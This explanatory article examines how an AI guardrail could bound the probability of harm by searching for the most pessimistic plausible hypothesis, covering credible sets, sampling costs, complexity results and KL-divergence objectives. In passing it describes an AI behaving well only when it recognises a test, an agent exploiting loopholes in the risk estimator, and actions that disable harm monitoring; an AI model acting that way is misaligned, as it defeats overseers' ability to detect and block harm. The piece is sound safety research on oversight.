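# Finding the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis with approximate inference

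## What has to be found, and why does the safety bound depend on it?

An AI guardrail is a program that estimates the probability that an AI system's proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The estimate depends on a hypothesis about how the world works. Usually several hypotheses fit the evidence about equally well but make different predictions about an untried action, so a guardrail that relies on one of them can be confidently wrong. Some proposed guardrails therefore reject an action if any credible hypothesis predicts serious harm. To follow that rule, a guardrail must find the credible hypothesis that predicts the most harm for each action, so the safety guarantee depends on how well it does that search.

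Yoshua Bengio gave the reasoning in his February 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. Suppose the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones. If it predicts that an action will cause harm, then at least one plausible hypothesis predicts harm. So if no plausible hypothesis predicts harm, the action is safe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues turned this argument into theorems in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), which appeared at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

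In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues for checking every action while the system runs, because tests before release are only spot checks. Tests can reveal problems, but passing them is weak evidence about how the system will behave in situations the testers did not think of, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

### Theories and their posterior weights

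Here, a theory is a complete probabilistic account of how the observed data arise. It assigns a probability to any set of observations and a probability of harm to each action in each context. Harm is a yes-or-no event, written H = 1 when it occurs. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm open. The theories also capture uncertainty about what "harm" means, so two theories may predict the same physical consequences of an action but differ on whether those consequences count as harmful.

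Suppose an AI system that runs a factory proposes cleaning the pipes with a new solvent. Under one theory the solvent is inert, and under another it reacts with residue in the pipes and gives off toxic gas. Both theories fit the factory's records, which cover other solvents.

Before any data arrive, each theory i has a prior probability P(i). A common choice favours simplicity: the prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. The data D then reweight the theories by how well each one accounts for them. The result is the posterior weight,

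P(i | D) = P(i) × P(D | i) / Σⱼ P(j) × P(D | j),

where P(D | i) is the likelihood, the probability of the data under theory i, and the sum runs over all theories. The unknown theory that actually generates the data is the true theory, written i* or τ*.

All the results below assume that the true theory is among those considered and has a prior above zero. Bengio and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. A coin is fair, but the only theories with a nonzero prior are that it lands heads with probability p, for some p above one half, and that it lands heads with probability 1 − p. As the coin is tossed more times, the ratio of the two posteriors never converges, and each wrong theory repeatedly becomes almost certain. Bengio hopes to meet the assumption by letting theories be computer programs of any length, which can at least express every explanation a human could conceive.

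### Why take the most pessimistic member of the committee?

Bengio and colleagues motivate the pessimistic choice with a committee of wise people who must judge a proposed action. Each member has a theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging the members' harm predictions gives each member an equal vote, which works as long as the member with the correct theory sides with the majority. But suppose nine of ten members put the probability of harm at 0.001 and the tenth puts it at 0.9. The average is about 0.09, so if the tenth member's theory is correct, the average understates the danger by a factor of ten. The highest prediction cannot understate the danger, whoever is right, because it is at least as high as the correct member's prediction.

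Relying on the most pessimistic theory only helps if the set of theories is restricted. If the set includes every conceivable theory, at least one will predict disaster for any given action, and the guardrail will block everything. Theories also differ in how well they are supported, and the posterior weight of each one measures how seriously to take it. The difficulty is combining a theory's weight with the harm it predicts so that the result still bounds the true probability of harm.

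The simplest way to combine the theories' harm predictions is the posterior average, which weights each prediction by its theory's posterior probability and adds them up. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", argues that averaging is better than ordinary training, which may settle on one of two equally good explanations and ignore the one that predicts harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, likewise build their guardrail on a network that approximates posterior probabilities. The average works when the two explanations have equal weight, and it is the natural figure for anyone who wants the expected harm and trusts the posterior. But it does not bound the harm under the true theory, and an explanation that predicts harm barely changes the average if its weight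 is one per cent.

Three theories about the solvent are enough to see the difference.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted harm | Weight × harm | Weight as a share of itself plus all likelier theories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: inert | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 1 |
| 2: sometimes reacts | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.091 |
| 3: nearly always reacts | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.01 |

The fourth column adds up to the posterior average harm probability, 0.0279. A guardrail that blocks actions when this average is above 0.1 would allow the solvent, even though the harm probability is above 0.1 under two of the three theories.

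### After enough independent data

Proposition 3.3 of Bengio and colleagues covers the easy case, in which the observations are independent and identically distributed: each is a fresh draw from one fixed distribution, the true theory τ*. The theories form a finite or countable set, and no two of them are the same distribution. Let x be the context, including the proposed action, and let τ̃ be any theory that maximizes posterior weight times predicted harm, P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D). Then, with probability 1, there is a number N such that, once the data contain at least N observations,

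P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ̃, D).

After enough data, the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm predicts at least as much harm as the true theory does. This is because the posterior concentrates on the true theory as independent data accumulate, and from some point on the true theory has more weight than any rival. A rival can then have a larger product only if it predicts more harm.

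In the example, the product rule selects Theory 2, with a product of 0.018, and reports a harm of 0.2. That is high enough if Theory 1 or Theory 2 is true, but far too low if Theory 3 is true, because the real figure is then 0.9. This would not contradict the proposition, which applies only after N observations, since Theory 3's weight of only 0.01 would mean that N had not been reached. But a guardrail could not determine whether N had been reached, because the proposition guarantees that N exists without giving its value. On average, each observation raises the logarithm of the ratio of the true theory's weight to a rival's by the relative entropy between them, a measure of how differently the two theories predict the data. A rival that predicts nearly the same data can therefore take a very long time to lose its weight.

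Another weakness is that the proof covers only the period when the true theory already has the largest weight. In that period, a guardrail could use the most probable theory and get the probability of harm exactly right. Before then, the product rule may behave sensibly (0.2 is a better warning than Theory 1's 0.001), but Proposition 3.3 does not guarantee that it will.

### When the data depend on each other

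An agent's actions change what it observes next, so the data that reach a real guardrail are seldom independent. For this case Bengio and colleagues let a theory be a distribution over whole infinite sequences of observations. Write Dₜ for the data up to time t and xₜ for the context at that time. Proposition 4.3 then holds for any δ above zero. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all times t and all contexts xₜ,

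P(Hₜ = 1 | Dₜ, τ*, xₜ) ≤ maxᵢ [ P(i | Dₜ) × P(Hₜ = 1 | Dₜ, τᵢ, xₜ) ] / (δ × P(i*)).

The maximum is over all theories, so the bound is the same largest product as before, divided by δP(i*). It applies from the first step rather than only after an unknown N. The probability 1 − δ is over the data, meaning that if the true theory generated many histories, the inequality would hold at every step in at least a fraction 1 − δ of them.

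Dividing by δP(i*) can make the bound too loose to be useful. Suppose the three theories in the example have equal priors of one third. The largest product is 0.018, so the bound is 0.54 at δ = 0.1 and 1.08 at δ = 0.05. The second bound gives no information, since no probability exceeds 1. The proof relies on the true theory's weight staying at or above δP(i*). Theory 3 has a weight of 0.01, so covering the possibility that it is true requires a δ of 0.03 or less, which makes the bound 1.8 or more. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this division can push the bound well above 1, and they recommend a different rule.

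That rule drops the product. It first decides which theories are plausible and then takes the highest harm prediction among them, with no discount for low weight. Rank the theories by posterior weight, largest first, as i¹, i², i³ and so on. For a threshold α above 0 and at most 1, the credible set is

Iᵅ = { iⁿ : P(iⁿ | Dₜ) ≥ α × [ P(i¹ | Dₜ) + … + P(iⁿ | Dₜ) ] }.

A theory belongs if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The most probable theory always belongs, and for any α above zero the set is finite. Proposition 4.5 states that if α < δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, for all times t and all contexts xₜ,

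P(Hₜ = 1 | Dₜ, τ*, xₜ) ≤ max over i in Iᵅ of P(Hₜ = 1 | Dₜ, τᵢ, xₜ).

The right-hand side is the cautious bound. It works because the true theory stays in the credible set with probability at least 1 − δ. The inverse of the true theory's posterior weight does not rise on average as data arrive, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the weight ever drops below δP(i*) is at most δ. Since α is smaller than δP(i*) and the bracketed sum in the definition never exceeds 1, a theory with weight of at least δP(i*) is always in the set.

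An unlucky start can do this much damage, as Bengio and colleagues show with two theories that disagree only about the first observation. Under the true theory, that observation is a 1 with probability δ, and under the rival it is certain to be a 1. If δ = 0.05 and the true theory has a prior of 0.1, one history in twenty starts with a 1, which lowers the true theory's weight to about 0.0055. Later evidence cannot restore that weight, because the two theories agree about everything after the first observation. A guardrail with α = 0.01 would then exclude the true theory permanently.

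In the three-theory example, the last column of the table determines which theories count as plausible. At α = 0.05, Theories 1 and 2 do, and the bound is 0.2. At α = 0.005, all three do, and the bound is 0.9. Proposition 4.5 guarantees each bound with confidence 1 − α/P(i*). With equal priors, that is 85 per cent for the bound of 0.2 and 98.5 per cent for the bound of 0.9. A smaller α raises the guaranteed confidence but blocks more actions. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among their open problems, because some simple theory may fit any amount of data and still assign a high probability of harm to harmless actions.

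### Choosing α

The credible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes a program that learns to act as a human demonstrator would. The program keeps a set of likely models of the demonstrator, using the same formula for membership, and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it. Those probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the program asks the demonstrator to choose. The imitator takes a minimum because it is dangerous to overestimate how likely the demonstrator is to take an action, whereas a guardrail takes a maximum because the danger is in underestimating harm.

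Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the truth. They acknowledge that this weight is unknown, because the truth is unknown, and they offer no general way to estimate it. In their toy problem, with about half a million models, they used α = 10⁻¹⁴. Under a prior that favours short descriptions, α may have to be far smaller. A true theory that takes 100 bits to write down starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰, and α has to be below that.

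They also suggest a partial solution that carries over to the harm bound. The program first learns from some data, and the resulting posterior becomes the new prior. If many theories have made bad predictions by then, the weight on the true theory will have grown greatly, and a much larger α will be enough. The gain is small if the false theories are ruled out one at a time, each after matching the true theory's predictions for a long time.

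More data may never eliminate some rivals to the true theory, but the credible set can still guard against the harms those rivals miss. Bengio and colleagues compare a true theory on which H = 1 means that harm has occurred with a rival on which H = 1 means that the monitoring system has recorded harm. While the monitoring works, the two theories predict the same observations, so the ratio of their weights stays equal to the ratio of their priors. They disagree about an action that would disable the monitoring, if the true theory counts such tampering as harm. With a small enough α, the credible set very likely contains both theories, so the guardrail can block even the first attempt at tampering.

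### If the search misses Theory 3

All of this applies to the maximum over the whole credible set. Suppose α = 0.005 and the program never finds Theory 3. It then uses only Theories 1 and 2 and rescales their weights to about 0.91 and 0.09. Both pass the membership test, so the program reports a bound of 0.2, whereas the full credible set gives 0.9. If the guardrail blocks actions with a bound above 0.3, the factory uses the solvent, even though the probability of toxic gas is 0.9 if Theory 3 is true.

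Lowering α does not help, because the test can only admit theories that the search has produced. Even at α = 0.000001, the program still reports 0.2. The absence of Theory 3 is also hard to detect from the posterior average, which falls from 0.0279 to 0.0191, a change that would look like ordinary numerical error. Proposition 4.5 still holds, but the program has computed a different quantity from the one in the proposition. Its output is no longer a sound bound, meaning one that is at least as large as the true harm with the claimed confidence.

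How much the loss matters depends on the other theories and on the limit. With a limit of 0.1, Theory 2 alone would have blocked the solvent. But there may not always be a milder theory that predicts enough harm to exceed the limit.

Bengio ranks the errors of an approximate search in the same way. If the program takes an implausible hypothesis seriously, it may block a harmless action, but it still has the correct hypothesis and can use it to recognize a harmful one. Slightly wrong probabilities call for more training and a margin of error. He calls only missing modes a "really serious danger". These are plausible hypotheses to which the approximation gives almost no weight. Under the credible-set rule, α determines which hypotheses count as plausible, and at α = 0.005 a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01 qualifies.

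### Amortized inference

A program can list every theory when there are only three. For theories rich enough to describe the world, the list is astronomically long, and the denominator of the posterior formula is a sum over all of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses wet grass as an example of the problem. The probability of wet grass given rain is easy to state, but the probability of rain given wet grass depends on every other way the grass could have got wet, including sprinklers. Markov chain Monte Carlo is an older remedy that moves from one hypothesis to another and, in the long run, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. This can take a very long time, because the chain has trouble crossing between clusters of good hypotheses when everything between them is improbable.

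Amortized inference does most of the computation during training. Developers train a neural network once, over many possible queries, either to draw theories from the posterior or to estimate the probabilities that depend on it. Each later query takes little more computation than a pass through the network. Developers can train the network without examples of correct theories, because they only have to compute the prior times the likelihood for any candidate theory. The training objective pushes the network to produce theories in proportion to that product. A network that met the objective perfectly would sample from the exact posterior.

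Approximate inference is attractive for a guardrail partly because it is fast, and a guardrail must judge every action before it happens. Bengio also expects a network to generalize to hypotheses it has not yet visited by exploiting regularities among hypotheses. He also values that the approximation can improve with computing power alone, through larger networks and longer training on the same data. These arguments are about what the method could do at scale. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that researchers have so far applied such samplers only to short theories in narrow domains, and the experiment by Bengio and colleagues used a bandit problem small enough for exact calculation.

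A network that samples from the posterior does not by itself find the maximum over the credible set. Bengio and colleagues list the search for a cautious theory as an open problem, separate from estimating the posterior. They tentatively propose amortizing this search as well, by sampling theories at a low temperature, which sharpens the distribution so that its highest points come up more often.

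## Why is this harder than estimating the posterior?

Suppose a program searches the credible set for theories that predict harm from the solvent, and the worst one it finds gives a probability of 0.2. The maximum over the whole set is at least 0.2, because checking more theories can only raise it. The search therefore gives a lower bound on the maximum, but a guardrail needs an upper bound on the probability of harm. If the search finds a plausible theory above the limit, the guardrail should block the action. Finding none is evidence of safety only to the extent that the search would probably have found such a theory if one existed.

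The posterior average is much easier to estimate than the maximum over the credible set. In the three-theory example, the average of 100 random draws from the posterior has a typical error of about 0.01 in either direction. There is also a 37 per cent chance that the draws miss Theory 3. Missing it hardly affects the average, but if Theory 3 belongs to the credible set, it lowers the estimated maximum from 0.9 to 0.2.

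In his February 2024 essay, Bengio asks for either a proof that no plausible hypothesis predicts serious harm, or a search so good that if it finds no such hypothesis, we can be confident that none exists.

### How many draws does plain sampling take?

The simplest search draws theories at random from the posterior and checks how much harm each one predicts. If the draws are exact and independent, the probability that N draws all miss a theory with posterior probability p is (1 − p)ᴺ. It therefore takes about 3/p draws to have a 95 per cent chance of finding that theory.

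| Weight of the theory | Draws for a 95% chance of finding it | Draws for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 298 | about 687 |
| 0.0001 | about 30,000 | about 69,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 300 million | about 690 million |

Raising the chance of finding a theory takes few extra draws, but the number of draws needed rises in inverse proportion to the theory's weight. Very small weights matter because the credible-set guarantee requires α to be below δP(i*). Under a prior that halves with every bit, a true theory 20 bits long starts with a weight of about 10⁻⁶. For a guarantee with 99 per cent confidence, δ is 0.01, so the threshold δP(i*) is about 10⁻⁸. Searching for theories with weights that low at 1,000 draws a second would take about three and a half days for each action judged. For a true theory of 100 bits, it would take about 10¹⁶ years even at a billion draws a second.

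These figures are for the worst case the guarantee covers. The true theory usually gains weight as evidence accumulates, and once its weight reaches 0.1, about 29 draws are enough. But the true theory is unknown when the guardrail runs, so there is no way to check whether that theory has reached 0.1 or is still far down the ranking. Steering the draws toward theories that predict harm could reduce the number needed, especially when few plausible theories predict it.

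### A new search for every action

The posterior depends only on the data, so the guardrail can reuse one estimate of it for every action until new data arrive. But the most pessimistic theory depends on the action. For example, a theory on which the solvent is deadly may predict no harm from raising the pressure in a boiler. Amortized inference does most of the computation for estimating the posterior during training, but Bengio and colleagues point out that finding the cautious theory still requires an optimization at run time.

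A program could store a large sample of theories and check all of them against each new action. It would not have to draw a new sample each time, but it could still need 300 million checks per action, and every new observation changes the weights. Errors would also persist, because if the true theory is missing from the stored sample, it is missing for every action.

Fresh searches fail independently, but the chance that at least one fails grows with the number of searches. Suppose each search has a 1 per cent chance of missing the theory that would block a harmful action. An agent that proposes 100 harmful actions then has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past the guardrail. This assumes that the misses are random. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator. An agent that had learned to find them would propose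 the actions on which the search tends to fail, so it would succeed more often.

### Deciding whether a theory is plausible

Once the search has found a pessimistic theory, the guardrail must check whether it belongs to the credible set. The prior times the likelihood may be easy to compute for one theory, but the test compares it with the total for that theory and all more likely ones, some of which the program may not have found. Bengio and colleagues call approximating the credible set "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior alone, whether by amortization or by Monte Carlo methods.

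The set can also be very large. It always consists of the most probable theories, because once one theory fails the test, every less probable theory fails too. Each additional theory must raise the cumulative weight by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α), and the total cannot exceed 1. If α is 10⁻⁸ and the most probable theory has a weight of 0.01, the set can contain up to about 460 million theories.

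A guardrail doesn't have to rank the theories. The proof by Bengio and colleagues relies only on the true theory's weight staying at or above α, so the guardrail could admit every theory whose weight is at least α and keep the same guarantee. The only total it would then need is the denominator of the posterior formula.

If the search misses some of the likelier theories, that total will be too small, which errs on the side of caution. Suppose the search finds Theories 2 and 3 but not Theory 1. The weight of Theory 3 then appears to be 0.1 instead of 0.01, so it passes the test at α = 0.05, and the bound rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The error is guaranteed to be cautious only if the program computes the prior times the likelihood exactly for each theory it finds. A neural network that estimates the weights directly can make them too low or too high.

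### When equivalent theories split the weight

Several programs can describe the same theory, which splits the theory's weight among them. Suppose Theory 3's weight of 0.01 is split equally among ten programs, so each has a weight of 0.001. At α = 0.005, the credible set included Theory 3 when it was a single entry, but it excludes all ten programs, and the bound falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The posterior average does not change, because the ten weights still add up to 0.01.

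The theorem for dependent data allows such duplicates and still holds here. If Theory 3 is correct, its prior of one third is also split ten ways, so the guaranteed confidence at α = 0.005 drops from 98.5 to 85 per cent. Restoring the 98.5 per cent guarantee requires an α ten times smaller. The program still finds the theory by sampling, because any of the ten versions will do and together they still come up in one draw out of a hundred, but it then rejects the theory as implausible.

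Splitting a harmless theory has the opposite effect. If Theory 1 has 1,000 equivalent versions, each has a weight of 0.0009, and Theories 2 and 3 move to the top of the ranking. At α = 0.05, Theory 3 now passes the test, because it has a tenth of the combined weight of Theories 2 and 3. The bound rises from 0.2 to 0.9, although neither the evidence nor any prediction has changed.

Merging the duplicates before the test would solve this, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike. Near-duplicates cause the same problem. For example, a theory of the solvent might include a reaction rate, and specifying that rate to more decimal places splits the theory into more versions, each with less weight. Even the small bandit experiment by Bengio and colleagues allowed duplicates, since different settings of its hidden variables could produce the same theory.

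### Partial theories

A complete theory also has to account for all the data, most of which have nothing to do with the solvent. Bengio and colleagues expect complete theories to be so large that calculating the bound with them is inefficient, and they list bounds based on partial explanations as an open problem. Before a dangerous decision, people tell cautious stories about what could go wrong, and a partial explanation would resemble one of these stories. Bounds based on partial explanations might also remove the need for the prior to give positive weight to a single model that is correct about everything.

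In the solvent example, "the solvent reacts with the residue" is a partial explanation that covers Theories 2 and 3. Its weight is the sum of theirs, 0.10, so it can be plausible even when neither complete theory is. But the harm it predicts is a weighted average over the two theories, (0.018 + 0.009) / 0.10 = 0.27. If Theory 3 is true, the real figure is 0.9. Grouping theories therefore brings back the averaging that the cautious bound was meant to avoid, this time within each group. Finding a group's weight also requires summing over every complete theory in it, and there may be astronomically many.

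### What complexity theory implies

Computer scientists have studied similar searches in Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network consists of a diagram, in which arrows between variables show direct dependence, and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. An explanation assigns values to unobserved variables. In a medical network, for example, an explanation of a patient's symptoms might specify which diseases the patient has.

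The most probable explanation (MPE) assigns a value to every unobserved variable. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) hypothesis assigns values to only some of them and sums over the rest. Bengio's version of the search looks for a hypothesis that has a high joint probability with harm. This is a MAP problem if the hypothesis assigns values to some variables in a network and we treat harm as an observation.

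Kwisthout (2011), in *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, collected the known results on how hard these tasks are in general.

| Task in a Bayesian network | Counterpart in the guardrail | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a complete explanation exceeds a given probability (MPE) | Finding a plausible complete theory | NP-complete |
| Decide whether a probability exceeds a given value | Estimating posterior probabilities | PP-complete |
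| Decide whether a partial explanation exceeds a given probability (MAP) | Finding a plausible partial theory that predicts harm | NP^PP-complete |
| Find the k-th most probable complete explanation | Ranking the theories | P^PP-complete (decision version) |
| Confirm that no complete explanation is more probable than a given one | Confirming that the search missed nothing | co-NP-complete |

In an NP-complete problem, a candidate solution is easy to check, but there may be exponentially many candidates. A PP-complete problem is a counting problem, in which we must decide whether more than half of an exponentially large set of possibilities have some property. MAP combines the two because checking each candidate is itself a counting problem. The last row formally expresses the asymmetry of the failed search. One better explanation refutes the claim that none exists, but no short proof of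 the claim is known in general.

Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, proved the result for MAP. They also showed that MAP is still NP-complete in polytrees, which are networks with at most one path between any two variables, even though exact probabilities are easy to compute in them. So even a fast, exact method of computing posterior probabilities would not, in general, make the search easy.

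Approximating the most probable explanation is also hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an explanation whose probability is within any fixed ratio of the highest. Kwisthout therefore rejects the common argument in cognitive science that this hardness does not matter because the mind only approximates. Finding the k-th most probable explanation is even harder. Kwisthout's *Complexity Results for Enumerating MPE and Partial MAP* proves the table's result for this problem and shows that the complexity is higher still when the explanations are partial.

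Some restrictions make the problems tractable. MPE is easy if the best explanation is very probable, or if the network has low treewidth, which roughly means that its variables form small clusters with few links between them. For MAP, Kwisthout's survey lists algorithms that need high probability and either low treewidth or few variables to sum over. A guardrail may have to find theories with weights near 10⁻⁸, so we cannot assume high probability. Low treewidth allows an algorithm to list the k best complete explanations, but the time grows in proportion to k, and a credible set may have hundreds of millions of members.

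All these results concern the worst case. The proofs encode logical formulas as networks, and a network that describes a factory may be much easier. *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* (2010) notes that many practical networks have structure that might make MAP easier. In the experiments in *Approximating MAP using Local Search* (2013), Park and Darwiche got very good approximations by starting from one candidate and improving it in a small number of steps.

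So the hardness results rule out an efficient method guaranteed to work on every network, and therefore on every computer program, since programs can represent such networks, but a useful search is still possible. Good average performance is enough for someone who wants a likely diagnosis. Using the search in a guardrail also requires knowing the probability that it has failed on the specific action being checked, which can't be determined from its success on other networks.

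### The objection that Bayesian inference has not worked at scale

When one of Bengio's co-authors introduced the 2024 paper to alignment researchers online, he expected most of them to reply that obtaining the Bayesian posterior was the hard part. He agreed, and thought Bengio probably would too.

Commentators on Bengio's February essay had already argued that if Bayesian methods improved on simpler ones, developers would be using them widely. The usual simpler method is an ensemble, a handful of networks trained from different random starting points. One commentator recalled that in 2021 ensembles of about four capable models gave better estimates of uncertainty than some explicitly Bayesian methods. Another argued that training an ensemble already amounts to drawing a few samples from the posterior.

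If that is right, the formula for plain sampling applies to ensembles too, and four networks have only about a 4 per cent chance of including a theory of weight 0.01. The critics accepted that a small ensemble cannot register very improbable theories, but they doubted that a guardrail would be usable if it took such theories into account. A theory such as "harm occurs whenever humans would not understand what is going on" might have enough weight to block almost every unfamiliar action.

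This objection supports a larger α, which would also greatly reduce the computation the search needs. At α = 0.01, about 300 draws would usually find any one member of the credible set. But the guarantee would then reach 90 per cent confidence only if the true theory had a prior above 0.1, which is implausible for any detailed account of the world. The critics may be right that small ensembles are the best practical choice, but such ensembles would not provide the guarantee Bengio wants.

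In his August 2024 post, Bengio writes that the estimates can converge to the true posterior as computing power grows, without more data. This is a general answer to these critics, though he did not address it to them. Convergence without more data matters for safety because developers can buy more computation but cannot collect data on catastrophes that have never happened. In his February essay, he adds that a system could use more computation at run time for a difficult action. He compares this to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, which refined its network's first guess by searching through possible continuations.

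Convergence in the limit is a weak claim, however, because plain sampling also converges and can take 10¹⁶ years to do so. Bengio's case depends on neural networks being far more efficient than sampling, and he describes the inefficiency of Bayesian inference as a problem the research must overcome. In a more recent interview, summarized by Wiblin, he argued that the new architecture need not cost more, while critics doubted that the approach would be as technically solid in practice. Lower cost would not be enough for a guardrail, because a cheaper network can still miss the one hypothesis that predicts disaster.

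## Which hypotheses do mode-seeking and mass-covering objectives lose?

Which hypotheses a trained network misses depends partly on its training objective, the number that training is meant to minimize. For a network that approximates a posterior, the objective measures how far the network's distribution, q, is from the true posterior, p. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be taken in two directions. A hypothesis missing from q increases the divergence far more in one direction than in the other.

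### Two directions of the KL divergence

Write pᵢ for the true posterior weight of theory i, and qᵢ for the weight the network gives it. The two divergences are

reverse KL: KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ × log(qᵢ / pᵢ)

forward KL: KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

Both are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

In reverse KL, each theory's term has a factor of qᵢ, so the term is zero for any theory the network gives no weight, however plausible that theory is. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explains that q determines where the two distributions are compared. Omitting a theory raises the divergence only indirectly, because the missing weight goes to other theories and their terms rise slightly. Putting weight on a theory that p almost rules out raises the divergence sharply, because the ratio qᵢ / pᵢ is then enormous.

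Forward KL multiplies each theory's log ratio, log(pᵢ/qᵢ), by pᵢ. If a theory has some posterior weight and qᵢ approaches zero, its term grows without limit. Putting weight qᵢ on an implausible theory adds little to the divergence, because pᵢ is close to zero.

When the network cannot match the posterior exactly, the fit with the lowest reverse KL therefore tends to cover one peak, or mode, closely and miss the others. Researchers call reverse KL mode-seeking. They call forward KL mass-covering, because its best fit covers everything that has posterior weight.

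### The cost of losing Theory 3

Suppose a network gives Theory 3 too little weight and divides the rest between Theories 1 and 2 in the correct ratio of ten to one.

| Weight given to Theory 3 | Reverse KL (nats) | Forward KL (nats) | Draws for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 (correct) | 0 | 0 | about 298 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.014 | about 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.009 | 0.036 | about 30,000 |
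| 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 | 0.082 | about 3 million |
| 0 | 0.010 | infinite | never found |

Dropping Theory 3 entirely gives a reverse KL of 0.010 nats, roughly the theory's own weight. The forward KL is infinite in that case, but a neural network rarely outputs a probability of exactly zero. If the network gives the theory a probability of 10⁻⁶, the forward KL is only 0.082 nats, although a search would need about three million draws to find the theory.

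The two objectives differ more in their gradients, which determine how training changes the network, than in their values. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives both formulas. If the network computes a score for each theory and converts the scores into probabilities, forward KL raises a theory's score in proportion to pᵢ − qᵢ. The reverse-KL gradient has an extra factor of qᵢ. When the network's weight on Theory 3 has fallen to 10⁻⁶, the upward gradient on its score is about 0.01 under forward KL and 0.000009 under reverse KL. Reverse-KL training therefore does almost nothing to restore a theory the network has lost. The forward-KL gradient is larger, but it never exceeds the theory's target weight pᵢ.

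Neither formula includes the predicted harm, so every KL divergence in the table would be the same if Theory 3 predicted no harm at all. Suppose a second network gives the three theories weights of 0.74, 0.25 and 0.01. It is badly wrong about Theories 1 and 2, but it gives Theory 3 the correct weight, so with a threshold of 0.005 the guardrail would still report a bound of 0.9. Its forward KL is 0.084 nats, slightly worse than the 0.082 of the network that gives Theory 3 almost no weight. Its reverse KL is 0.111 nats, compared with 0.010 for that network. Both objectives would therefore rank the network that nearly drops the dangerous theory higher.

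Forward KL's penalty for underweighting a theory shrinks with the theory's weight, and the guarantee may require finding theories with weights near 10⁻⁸. Reducing such a weight to 10⁻¹² increases the divergence by about 10⁻⁷ nats, which is far too little to notice among the network's other errors.

A low enough forward KL guarantees coverage. *TMPO* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning diffusion models, uses Pinsker's inequality to show that no item's probability can be wrong by more than the square root of half the forward KL. By this bound, training would have to reduce the forward KL to 0.00005 nats to ensure that Theory 3 keeps at least half its weight. Pinsker's inequality is loose here, and a direct calculation shows that 0.0019 nats is enough. But for a theory of weight 10⁻⁸, even the direct calculation requires about 2 × 10⁻⁹ nats.

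### Between and beyond the two

The two KL divergences belong to a larger family, the α-divergences. The literature writes the family's index as α, but it has nothing to do with the credible-set threshold, so the formula here uses λ:

D(p ‖ q) = [ 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ^λ × qᵢ^(1−λ) ] / [ λ(1 − λ) ].

As λ approaches 0 this becomes reverse KL, and as λ approaches 1 it becomes forward KL. Minka (2005) showed in *Divergence measures and message passing* that, for any λ below 1, leaving out a theory of weight w adds w / (1 − λ) to the divergence. For Theory 3 that is 0.010 at λ = 0, 0.02 at λ = 0.5 and 0.1 at λ = 0.9. The increase is infinite for λ of 1 or more. With λ between 0 and 1, the best fit tends to cover several modes but still leaves out those far from most of the weight.

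Developers already use this range of divergences to control how varied a language model's answers are. According to *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers implicitly minimizes a reverse KL, and using an intermediate divergence instead can make training less mode-seeking and increase coverage.

Raising λ above 1, the forward KL case, makes the penalty for a near-omission much larger. Giving Theory 3 a weight of 10⁻⁶ incurs a penalty of about 50 at λ = 2, compared with 0.082 at λ = 1. This larger penalty is hard to estimate from samples because it comes almost entirely from Theory 3, which appears in one posterior draw out of a hundred and then contributes a ratio pᵢ / qᵢ of 10,000. A batch without Theory 3 would show almost no penalty. The penalty also depends on weight rather than harm, so cutting a weight from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² adds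 only 0.00005, even at λ = 2.

### What each objective needs

Reverse KL is popular largely because it is easy to use. The program draws theories from its own network and computes the prior times the likelihood for each one. It does not need P(D), the denominator of the posterior formula, because dividing by P(D) only adds a constant to the objective. The LMU Munich lecture slides Introduction to Machine Learning show that this constant does not affect the gradient. The objectives for GFlowNets, a family of trained samplers that Bengio helped develop, also need only the prior times the likelihood.

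The network learns only from theories it already draws, so it can fail to recover one it has dropped. If it has dropped Theory 3 and kept the other two in the right ratio, then qᵢ divided by the product of the prior and the likelihood is the same for every theory it draws, as it would be for a perfect posterior. The constant would differ by 0.010 nats between the two cases, but detecting this requires knowing P(D).

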